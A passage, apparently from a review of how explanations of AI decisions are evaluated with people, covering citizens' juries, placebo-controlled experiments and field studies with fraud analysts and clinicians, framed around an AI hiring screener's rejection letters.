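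Discussion may also have made the views within each jury more alike. In the case about job applicants, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while the Coventry jury strongly preferred the random forest, although both had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. The 18 members of each jury spent a week talking to each other, so their answers weren't independent, and the evidence is closer to a sample of two groups than of 36 separate people.

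Even without discussion, people's priorities can change when they have to choose. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In one, participants rated how important explanations were for systems with accuracies between 60% and 90%, and the average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy. In another, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that was "not at all explainable" and one with the opposite qualities. They leaned towards accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

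The jurors showed the same pattern. In the kidney case, 13 of them called an explanation at least fairly important, yet 33 chose the system that gave none. At least ten jurors therefore valued an explanation but cared more about something else.

The slider makes accuracy look better than it should, though, because an AI that is perfectly explainable but never right is useless. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned making fewer mistakes, may have raised its appeal. They found that people favoured accuracy more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although these effects were very small. Good jobs are scarce too, yet the jurors mostly wanted explanations for job applicants, so scarcity alone can't explain when people prefer accuracy.

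The Ada Lovelace Institute's national survey *How do people feel about AI* (2025) found that 62% of the UK public think an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, while 8% think accuracy is more important. By contrast, none of the 36 jurors in the citizens' juries concluded that every context requires an explanation.

Much of this gap is probably due to the different answers people could choose from. The 62% seems to include the 37% who said that humans should make the decisions, which wasn't one of the three systems the jurors could choose. That would leave about a quarter of the public who want AI to make the decisions and always give an explanation. The survey also asked about AI decisions in general, so people may have pictured anything from a parking fine to a cancer diagnosis. Answers also varied by age. People aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes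 be given even if it reduces accuracy, while people aged 55 and over most often wanted a human to decide and explain.

A company should not put the 62% figure or the jurors' votes into a requirement as "what the public wants". It would do better to describe its own case to people, including what happens to those who get a wrong decision, and ask them to choose among the options it actually has.

### Was the trade-off realistic?

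The organisers picked accuracies of 75%, 85% and 95% to give jurors a clear choice, knowing that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explainability artificial. Methods such as LIME can explain an accurate model without changing it, though not always faithfully. Van der Veer and colleagues add that a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. In the ICO's discussions with industry, some senior managers thought cost was a bigger obstacle than technology.

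The jurors never had to choose between a faithful explanation and one that merely sounded good. A company that uses a language model for screening does face this choice, because the model will write reasons for every rejection if asked.

The three systems also had fixed accuracies, which didn't account for people using explanations to correct mistakes. Suppose each system assesses 1,000 applicants. The expert system makes 250 mistakes, the random forest makes 150, and the deep learning system makes 50. If explanations helped people reverse 200 of the expert system's mistakes, or 100 of the random forest's, without overturning any correct decisions, that system would become as accurate as the deep learning system. Corrections on that scale may be unlikely, but the jurors had no figures on how many to expect.

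It is also unclear what "95% accurate" means for a shortlist when, as the jurors noticed, there may be no single right answer.

*Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021) interprets the jury results as showing ambivalence more than a clear preference, and argues that the findings "might be otherwise" with other metrics and forms of explanation. The ambivalence interpretation seems right for the job applicant case, where the middle option was the most popular, but it is less convincing for the kidney case, where 33 of 36 people chose the same system.

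### More recent deliberation

Later public deliberations have mostly concerned healthcare and asked broader questions. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (2026) describes a 2023 Australian jury that considered when, if ever, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. An Irish jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations. Ryan's *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare* (2025) reports that the jury called for transparency and patient choice. *Community perspectives on health AI* (2026) covers five community deliberations in Michigan, where participants wanted to know when and how their healthcare uses AI.

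These groups asked for openness in the same field where the 2019 jurors had been so willing to do without explanations. The two findings are compatible, because a patient may want to know that an AI read her scan without wanting to know how. The 2019 jurors were also choosing between three systems in which more explanation meant less accuracy, and the newer groups were not.

There is less evidence on hiring. The RSA, a British charity, held separate juries, and its *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants worried about a lack of explainability in recruitment and wanted an external body to set and enforce guidelines for employers.

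The ICO's jurors heard what kind of explanation each system might give, but nobody asked them about the explanation's format, content or timing. A new jury could read several rejection letters and discuss which one an applicant deserves, but it couldn't establish which one applicants would understand correctly.

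## Controlled experiments with simplified tasks

Suppose the company is still choosing between two rejection letters, one with a counterfactual and one with a list of the features that most affected the decision. To learn which letter helps more people judge whether they have grounds for an appeal, the company has to give people the letters and count how many judge correctly with each.

In a controlled experiment, chance decides who gets which letter, so the groups differ only randomly at the start. As *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains, researchers can then attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment rather than to pre-existing differences. If participants picked their own letter, the counts would mean little, because people who are good with numbers might pick the list and might have done just as well with the other letter. An interview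 can reveal what people want from an explanation, but researchers need a comparison like this to find out whether the explanation changes what people can do.

### Testing two rejection letters

The company could recruit job seekers online and show each of them ten invented applications, along with the screening rules, the verdict "fail" and a letter. In five of the ten, the screener has broken the rules, for example by counting parental leave as unemployment. Participants say whether each applicant has grounds for an appeal. Chance assigns every participant to one of four conditions:

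| Condition | What the letter adds to the verdict |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Placebo | "Our system compared your application with the requirements for this job." |
| Counterfactual | "With a gap of under six months you would have passed." |
| Feature list | "These counted most: employment gap, no payroll certificate, short last job." |

*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) calls a condition without explanations especially important when nobody knows yet whether explanations have any effect. But *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing against this condition alone is flawed, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make people more satisfied. The placebo condition addresses this. If the counterfactual letter does better than no explanation but no better than the placebo, people probably benefited from getting a reason, whatever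 its content. The random heatmaps in the hotel review experiment served the same purpose.

Psychologists found that people comply with a request more often when it comes with a reason, even an empty one. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested this with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, an empty "placebo" explanation or a real one. Placebos led to about as much trust as real explanations, although a study with only 30 people could easily miss a difference. Shymanski et al. summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, placebos raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In another, placebos made people agree with an AI classifier much more often.

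Placebo explanations need careful wording. *Quality Without Usefulness* used explanations written for a different case. In hiring, such placebos might leave readers doing worse than with no explanation at all, because a letter about an eighteen-month gap would look absurd next to a CV without one. A vague but true sentence, like the one in the table, avoids this.

The company also has to decide how many people to recruit. Suppose people judge 60% of cases correctly with one letter, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% with the other. By the usual standards, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If each person judges one case, each group needs about

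*n* = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353 people

Giving each person ten cases reduces this number, but by less than a factor of ten, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between those answers is 0.1, the company needs about 67 people per group. To detect the same rise in only the five cases where the screener broke the rules, it needs about 99 per group.

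Finally, the company should write down its main comparison before it collects any data, which researchers call preregistration. Otherwise, with four groups and several outcomes, it could try a dozen comparisons and report whichever one came out well.

### Cases where the model is wrong

If nobody appealed after reading a letter, their answers would be correct in the five of the ten cases where the screener followed the rules, which is the same average score as tossing a coin. The company therefore has to score the two kinds of case separately, because it wants appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept the verdict when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that researchers who set out to increase trust tend to neglect whether people reject wrong verdicts.

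Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, show how much separate scoring can reveal. They recruited high school graduates, who knew the basics of maths, physics and chemistry but mostly couldn't solve problems from a hard engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with a language model's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Chance assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Since half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the published figures:

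| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People made equally many correct judgements with full reasoning and with two-sided arguments. With either, they accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 8 points when they saw only the answer. The main difference was that people who read the full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong. These results don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning persuades without informing and that only two-sided arguments really help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

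Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A hiring manager who needs to catch wrongful rejections would do better with arguments on both sides. The groups were also small. Even if all participants had been equally able, the margin of error for the difference in correct judgements between two groups would be about 10 points, and the largest difference in the table is less than 7.

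### Predicting what a model will do

Many experiments measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that people can do well on such tests without understanding the model at all, and they designed theirs to prevent it:

- **Separate examples.** In the forward test, people study explanations for some inputs and make predictions about others. An explanation that ends with "probability of failing: 92%" would otherwise give the answer away.
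- **A baseline.** People first make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- **Balance.** The model is wrong on half of the inputs. The models in this experiment were right 81% to 83% of the time, so on ordinary inputs, people could have predicted their output well by simply giving the right answer themselves.
- **No skipping.** People have to predict every output, so a method gets no advantage from explanations that cover only a few easy cases.

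The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether a model would classify a film review as positive or negative, or whether it would predict that someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input.

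The five methods were LIME, rules that nearly guarantee an output (Anchor), the most similar typical case (Prototype), a series of edits that changes the output (Decision Boundary), and a combination of all four. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
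| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The columns overlap because they divide the same 2,166 answers once by data and once by test. Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points. With twenty comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no method worked. The experiment also had no group that studied the examples a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement in the forward test could come from practice. The safest conclusion is that most of these explanations didn't help much, and that the experiment was too small to detect modest benefits.

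In one of the failures, the model had classified "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" in its place, so people couldn't apply the rule. If the bookkeeper wants to know what would happen if she filled the gap in her CV with a part-time course, a letter with only the explanation that her current CV fails because of the gap would be just as unhelpful.

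Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no evidence that these ratings predicted success. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly help.

### Preference and performance

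*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with the decision it stood in for. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of a meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

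In the simplified task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, and guessed what the AI would answer. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 got the AI's answer with explanations, 19 got the answer alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both types, one after the other.

| | Guessing: photographs | Guessing: ingredients | Deciding: photographs | Deciding: ingredients |
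|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers preferred the photographs, while people who made the decision preferred the ingredients. The guessing task gave no evidence that either type would be better for catching mistakes. But in the decision task, people overruled the AI's wrong answers much more often with photographs, even though they liked and trusted that type less.

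The overall results would have hidden this. When the AI was right, people were correct 78% of the time with photographs and 81% with ingredients, not a significant difference. Since the AI was right in three quarters of cases, the overall averages are about 74% with photographs and 73% with ingredients. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, ingredients would look slightly better, at 79% against 77%. A company that tested explanations on a fairly accurate screener and looked only at the average could pick the one that makes its managers worse at catching errors.

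Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the guessing task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making decisions can ignore it. The ingredient lists took more effort, so people may have skipped them and followed the AI. A follow-up with 11 people gives this idea some support. They made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the photographs, much like the people who had guessed. Having to talk probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. If so, researchers who ask participants to think aloud may be changing the behaviour they want to observe.

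The reversal could have other causes. Participants weren't randomly assigned to tasks, those who made decisions earned $5 instead of $2, and the explanations differed slightly. There was also no placebo explanation, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain from explanations (74% correct, against 68% with the AI's answer alone) came from their content. However, the mere presence of an explanation can't account for a difference between two real ones, and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

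Preference is also a poor target for training language models to explain themselves. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people used hints about what to look for to judge whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Language models were good at this task, but people who read their hints were right only 51.3% of the time. The researchers trained a model to write hints that would lead people to correct decisions. In a randomised experiment with 1,277 people and seven conditions, these hints raised accuracy to an estimated 63.8%, over 8 points higher than any alternative, including hints from a model trained on what people prefer.

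### Transparency and the detection of mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see exactly how a model works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 crowdworkers estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom. Some people saw the formula ("clear") and others saw only its predictions ("black box"). The formula used either two features or eight. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the flats, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

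In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers measured three outcomes, where *m* is the model's prediction, *g* the person's guess at it and *e* the person's estimate of the price:

- **Simulation error**, |*m* − *g*|. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best.
- **Deviation**, |*m* − *e*|, on ordinary flats. There was no significant difference between the clear two-feature model and the black box with eight, although people would have done better on average by copying the model.
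- **Deviation on unusual flats**, where a larger number is better because the model was wrong. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who saw the formula corrected it less than people who didn't.

People could therefore understand a model better and still be worse at noticing its mistakes. The formula was a completely faithful explanation, so faithfulness doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors.

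The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and gave almost the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that people who first looked at the flat on its own were more likely to notice it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by telling some participants that a flat was unusual. Among participants who weren't told, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among those who were told.

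A hiring manager with the screener's full scoring formula might similarly check how the points add up and miss that the applicant trained abroad, under a certificate the screener doesn't recognise. The company could ask the manager to read the CV before seeing the score, or warn him when a CV is unusual. The evidence for warnings is more direct, but they work only if another program can detect unusual CVs. The experiments also tested only a few unusual flats, all of which the model overpriced for the same reason.

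### Following a language model's reasoning

Most language models have no formula that a person could read, but they do produce reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in that reasoning led to later ones. The researchers deleted only one sentence from a model's reasoning and had the model rewrite the next sentence. If the rewritten sentence had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

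Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions of this kind. Each question marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence, and showed how the model would have continued without it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who took longer did no better. The most popular answer was right on only 40% of the questions. People did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen3 (21%), so some models' reasoning may be easier to follow.

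One of the examples supports a milder interpretation than the numbers do. The model is working out how far James runs in a week, and writes that each sprint is 60 metres. According to the test, this depends on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though the natural guess is a sentence that gave the distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model would have started by planning what to find, but it might well have mentioned the 60 metres soon after and reached the same total. The test measures what triggers the next sentence, not what the final answer depends on.

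The low scores are discouraging for a developer who wants to know why the reasoning went wrong. The bookkeeper wants to know whether her parental leave changed the verdict, and this test can't show how well reading the reasoning would help her find out. The problems were also school maths that the models always solved. Everyone read the same texts, so the study doesn't compare people who had the reasoning with people who didn't.

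### Explanations that help or persuade but are false

The main objection to using such experiments to decide whether an explanation is valid is that people can do well in them, or feel convinced, because of an explanation that misdescribes the model. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found the reverse problem with an image classifier. People underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of what they had observed while using it. A developer who relied on such reactions would have a reason to replace accurate explanations that people find strange with more familiar but false ones.

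Measuring decisions instead of trust doesn't remove the problem. The training method of Shu and colleagues rewards hints that lead people to the right decision, whether or not those hints describe how the model would judge the text. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to spot AI writing. But if a company trained a model to write rejection letters this way, the letters could lead applicants to correct conclusions about an appeal by giving reasons that had nothing to do with the screener's verdict. An applicant who based her appeal on those reasons would not be contesting the actual grounds for her rejection.

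Prediction tasks offer some protection against false explanations, because researchers check people's answers against the model's real behaviour. If a letter wrongly gives a missing certificate as the reason for a rejection, people who believe it will predict a pass once the applicant adds the certificate, and they will be wrong. But this works only if the test includes such cases. If everyone without a certificate also has an employment gap, people can predict every verdict correctly while believing the wrong reason.

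Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, reply that one experiment shouldn't have to settle both questions. They separate the algorithm that extracts information from a model from the text or picture that presents it. Technical tests should check whether the algorithm's output is correct, while experiments with people should test the presentation in the setting where people will use it. They compare this to software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally check whether it meets users' needs. They consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one a wasted effort.

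For the rejection letters, the company would first change the gap on many CVs and check that the verdict changes when the letter implies it should. Only letters that passed would go into the experiment with job seekers. A failure would then be easier to trace, since the company would already know the information was correct.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (September 2026) used a similar division to test whether people understand causes better from a story than from a plain description. Their program wrote both texts from one list of checked facts and kept their lengths within 10% of each other, and 120 people received each version. Participants answered six questions about two causal diagrams, one on private tutoring and one on interest rates. The researchers supplied these diagrams, so the study did not test how well stories describe what happens inside an AI model.

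Story readers got 91.5% of the answers right and the others 87.9%. The main analysis found no reliable overall benefit, with the odds of a correct answer 1.55 times as high with the story (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10), but a secondary analysis found a significant effect. The questions were probably too easy to measure the difference well, since 77% of participants got all six right. The clearest gain, about 9 points, was on questions about what happens to an effect when a step between cause and outcome stays fixed. For example, tutoring may affect exam results partly through sleep, so an analyst who holds sleep constant leaves out part of the effect. Stories also made people feel more present in the situation but did not make them trust the model more.

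In separate sessions, 24 other people could switch freely between the diagram, the description and the story. Many used the story when they didn't understand why two things were connected, and the description to confirm the direction of an effect. Seven found the story's characters or plot distracting. A rejection letter could therefore start with one plain sentence and offer a longer account on request, though Deng and colleagues have not yet tested this design.

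The two-part approach also has limits. Correct information can still leave people with a false belief, as when Jin and colleagues' interviewees mistook feature weights for causes. A technical test of the weights wouldn't detect this, and neither would an experiment that only asked whether people found the weights clear. Sokol and Vogt also want tests of the complete system, but they suggest that a new counterfactual algorithm needs only technical tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. That is hard to reconcile with their warning that results often don't carry over between settings. For example, a counterfactual that works well for a loan applicant might confuse a job applicant who can't undo a gap in her CV.

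### From results to requirements

The bookkeeper probably has the most to gain from experiments like these of anyone in the hiring example. She is a lay reader with a single letter, and her task of working out whether the verdict broke the rules is close to the simplified one. If job seekers could do this with the counterfactual letter but not with the feature list, the placebo or the bare verdict, the company would have good grounds for requiring a counterfactual in its letters to similar applicants, as long as the letters also pass the technical test. It would still have to decide how many applicants must succeed.

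For the hiring manager, success on a simplified task establishes much less. People in the meal experiment guessed the AI's answers equally well with either explanation, so their guesses did not predict which explanation would help them overrule it. Failure is more informative. If people with nothing else to do can't work out from an explanation what the screener will do, a manager with eighty CVs to read probably can't either, unless his recruitment experience makes the explanation clearer to him. A single good experiment can also rule out a general assumption. After the results on flat prices, a company can't assume that a manager who sees the full formula will catch more errors, so it needs a separate requirement for catching errors, with its own test.

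Crowdworkers differ from the people who will use the explanations in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The meal tasks took seven to ten minutes on average and nobody had to eat the food, so participants may have put in less effort than they would on a real decision. But they worked without interruptions or a backlog, and researchers excluded those who failed simple attention checks, so they may have read the explanations more carefully than a busy manager would. They also had no specialist knowledge, and only experiments with specialists can show how much that matters.

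The experiments also fit many errors into a short time. Participants saw a wrong answer in a quarter or half of cases, which kept them alert to mistakes. A manager whose screener errs once in fifty CVs may stop checking after a week without errors, or may learn over several months which kinds of CV it gets wrong. Participants also judge strangers' applications, whereas the bookkeeper reads about her own and may be angry or hoping for a reason to appeal.

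Paying for correct answers raises the stakes only slightly. A participant in the experiment by Palod and colleagues who accepted a wrong answer lost 25 cents. A manager who accepts a wrongful rejection may lose the best bookkeeper who applied, but may never find out. It isn't obvious whether the participant or the manager has more reason to check.

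## Experiments with practitioners doing their own work

Few researchers have run application-grounded experiments, which test explanations with professionals doing their real work. In two of the most informative, run about a year apart, the same three people looked for credit card fraud, but the experiments led to different conclusions.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

An online retailer used a model to score each purchase for fraud risk. Software approved purchases with low scores and declined those with high scores. Human analysts reviewed the rest, which were uncertain, using details such as the addresses, the device and the card's history.

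In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed past purchases from this uncertain band. They first saw only the purchase details, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The lists came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

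For Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, this design was still too far from the job. They recruited the same analysts again and changed the following:

| | 2021 experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of purchases that were fraud | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the real rate |
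| Main outcomes | Accuracy and time | Revenue lost through wrong decisions, and time |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random features; irrelevant features |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

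The irrelevant features included the last two digits of the computer's IP address. The results were:

| Shown to the analysts | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
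| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made them faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions.

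The share of fraud could account for part of this. In the first experiment, the analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud. They probably expected most purchases to be honest, as at work, and so did badly on a sample that was half fraud. If only 15% of purchases had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of the fraud and declined the same share of honest purchases, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then have looked better than having no model. The score would still have come last, so the share of fraud can't fully explain why the score helped in 2022.

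The second change was the outcome measure. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the retailer loses more by approving a fraudulent purchase than by declining an honest one. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud of $100 costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. A wrongly declined purchase of $100 costs $80, since the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. They also assumed that an honest customer is worth four times the current purchase in the long run. The share of revenue lost is then

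(3*F* + 0.8*D*) / 4*H*

where *F* is the value of the fraud that analysts approved, *D* the value of the honest purchases they declined, and *H* the value of all honest purchases.

Someone who approved every purchase in the 2022 experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and honest purchases were worth the same on average, this would have lost about 13% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. Analysts using LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss, although neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone.

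In the 2021 experiment, analysts who were unsure had to guess. In 2022, they could refer a purchase to a senior analyst, which the researchers counted as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes. Analysts referred 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it. If the average times include the ten minutes, as they appear to, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by the score came from fewer referrals. The 2021 experiment could not measure that saving because it did not allow referrals.

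The analysts made about equally good decisions with LIME and with placebos, so the content of the explanations mattered little. They could still tell good explanations from bad ones. They were sure of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the information much lower with placebos, so a retailer that relied on their ratings might have bought LIME.

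Sample size also accounts for some of the apparent disagreement between the experiments. In the 2021 experiment, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Jesus and colleagues report that none of these gains was statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the result as a significant increase. The experiments conflict on whether the score itself helped, but neither established that explanations improved on the score alone.

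Neither design can separate the effect of the score from the effect of practice, because both introduced the details, the score and the explanations in the same order. In the 2022 study, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last. By the time they reached the placebos, the analysts may have learned to skip the list, which would explain why they were slower with SHAP than with random features. Since Amarasinghe and colleagues made all their changes at once, they can't tell which one mattered most.

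The experiments support the requirement that an explanation for analysts who review uncertain purchases should reduce losses or save time compared with the score alone. None of the three methods did either at this retailer. In the interviews, the analysts asked for reasons they could check against the purchase details, a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been, and all the important information on one screen. These features would be good to test next.

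One alternative is to explain the case instead of the model. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the 2022 experiment, describe a study of matching papers to suitable reviewers. Popular explanation methods led to worse decisions, but participants did better when the tool highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile. However, the participants stood in for the conference organisers who normally do the matching.

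### Doctors and a biased model

A fraud analyst mostly needs help with uncertain cases, while a doctor may also need protection from a model that is confidently wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations provide that protection. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The study randomized whether the AI's ratings came with a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

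Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others, including one that gave every patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not restore their accuracy, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

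To benefit from that heatmap, a doctor has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, remember that bones get thinner with age, and conclude that the model is relying on age. This is a lot to ask of someone diagnosing a patient. A written warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in people over 80 would spare the doctor these steps, but someone would have to find the bias first.

The result supports a separate requirement for clinicians who are expected to catch a model's mistakes. The explanation must let them recognise when the model's reason is bad, which heatmaps alone did not do.

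Heatmaps have added little in other tests with specialists. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, users who got explanations of a system for recognising genetic syndromes lost slightly more confidence when the AI was wrong and gained slightly more when it was right. These differences would be useful if real, but the uncertainty was too large to establish them.

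*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

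However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Better advice could therefore account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The reasoning still showed a benefit in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but there was no significant benefit in the cases where the advice was equally good in every group.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify wrong advice. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, 25% to 31% when they saw only a diagnosis, and 63% to 80% when they saw a list. They followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), so they may not have checked the reasoning closely.

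When radiologists work with a model that is often wrong, this is a good reason not to show them five ranked diagnoses, but only weak evidence for requiring step-by-step reasoning. A placebo explanation would help show whether the content of the reasoning matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to make placebos for clinicians. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in 10 cases, had experts check that none of the results happened to make medical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

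### Software engineers

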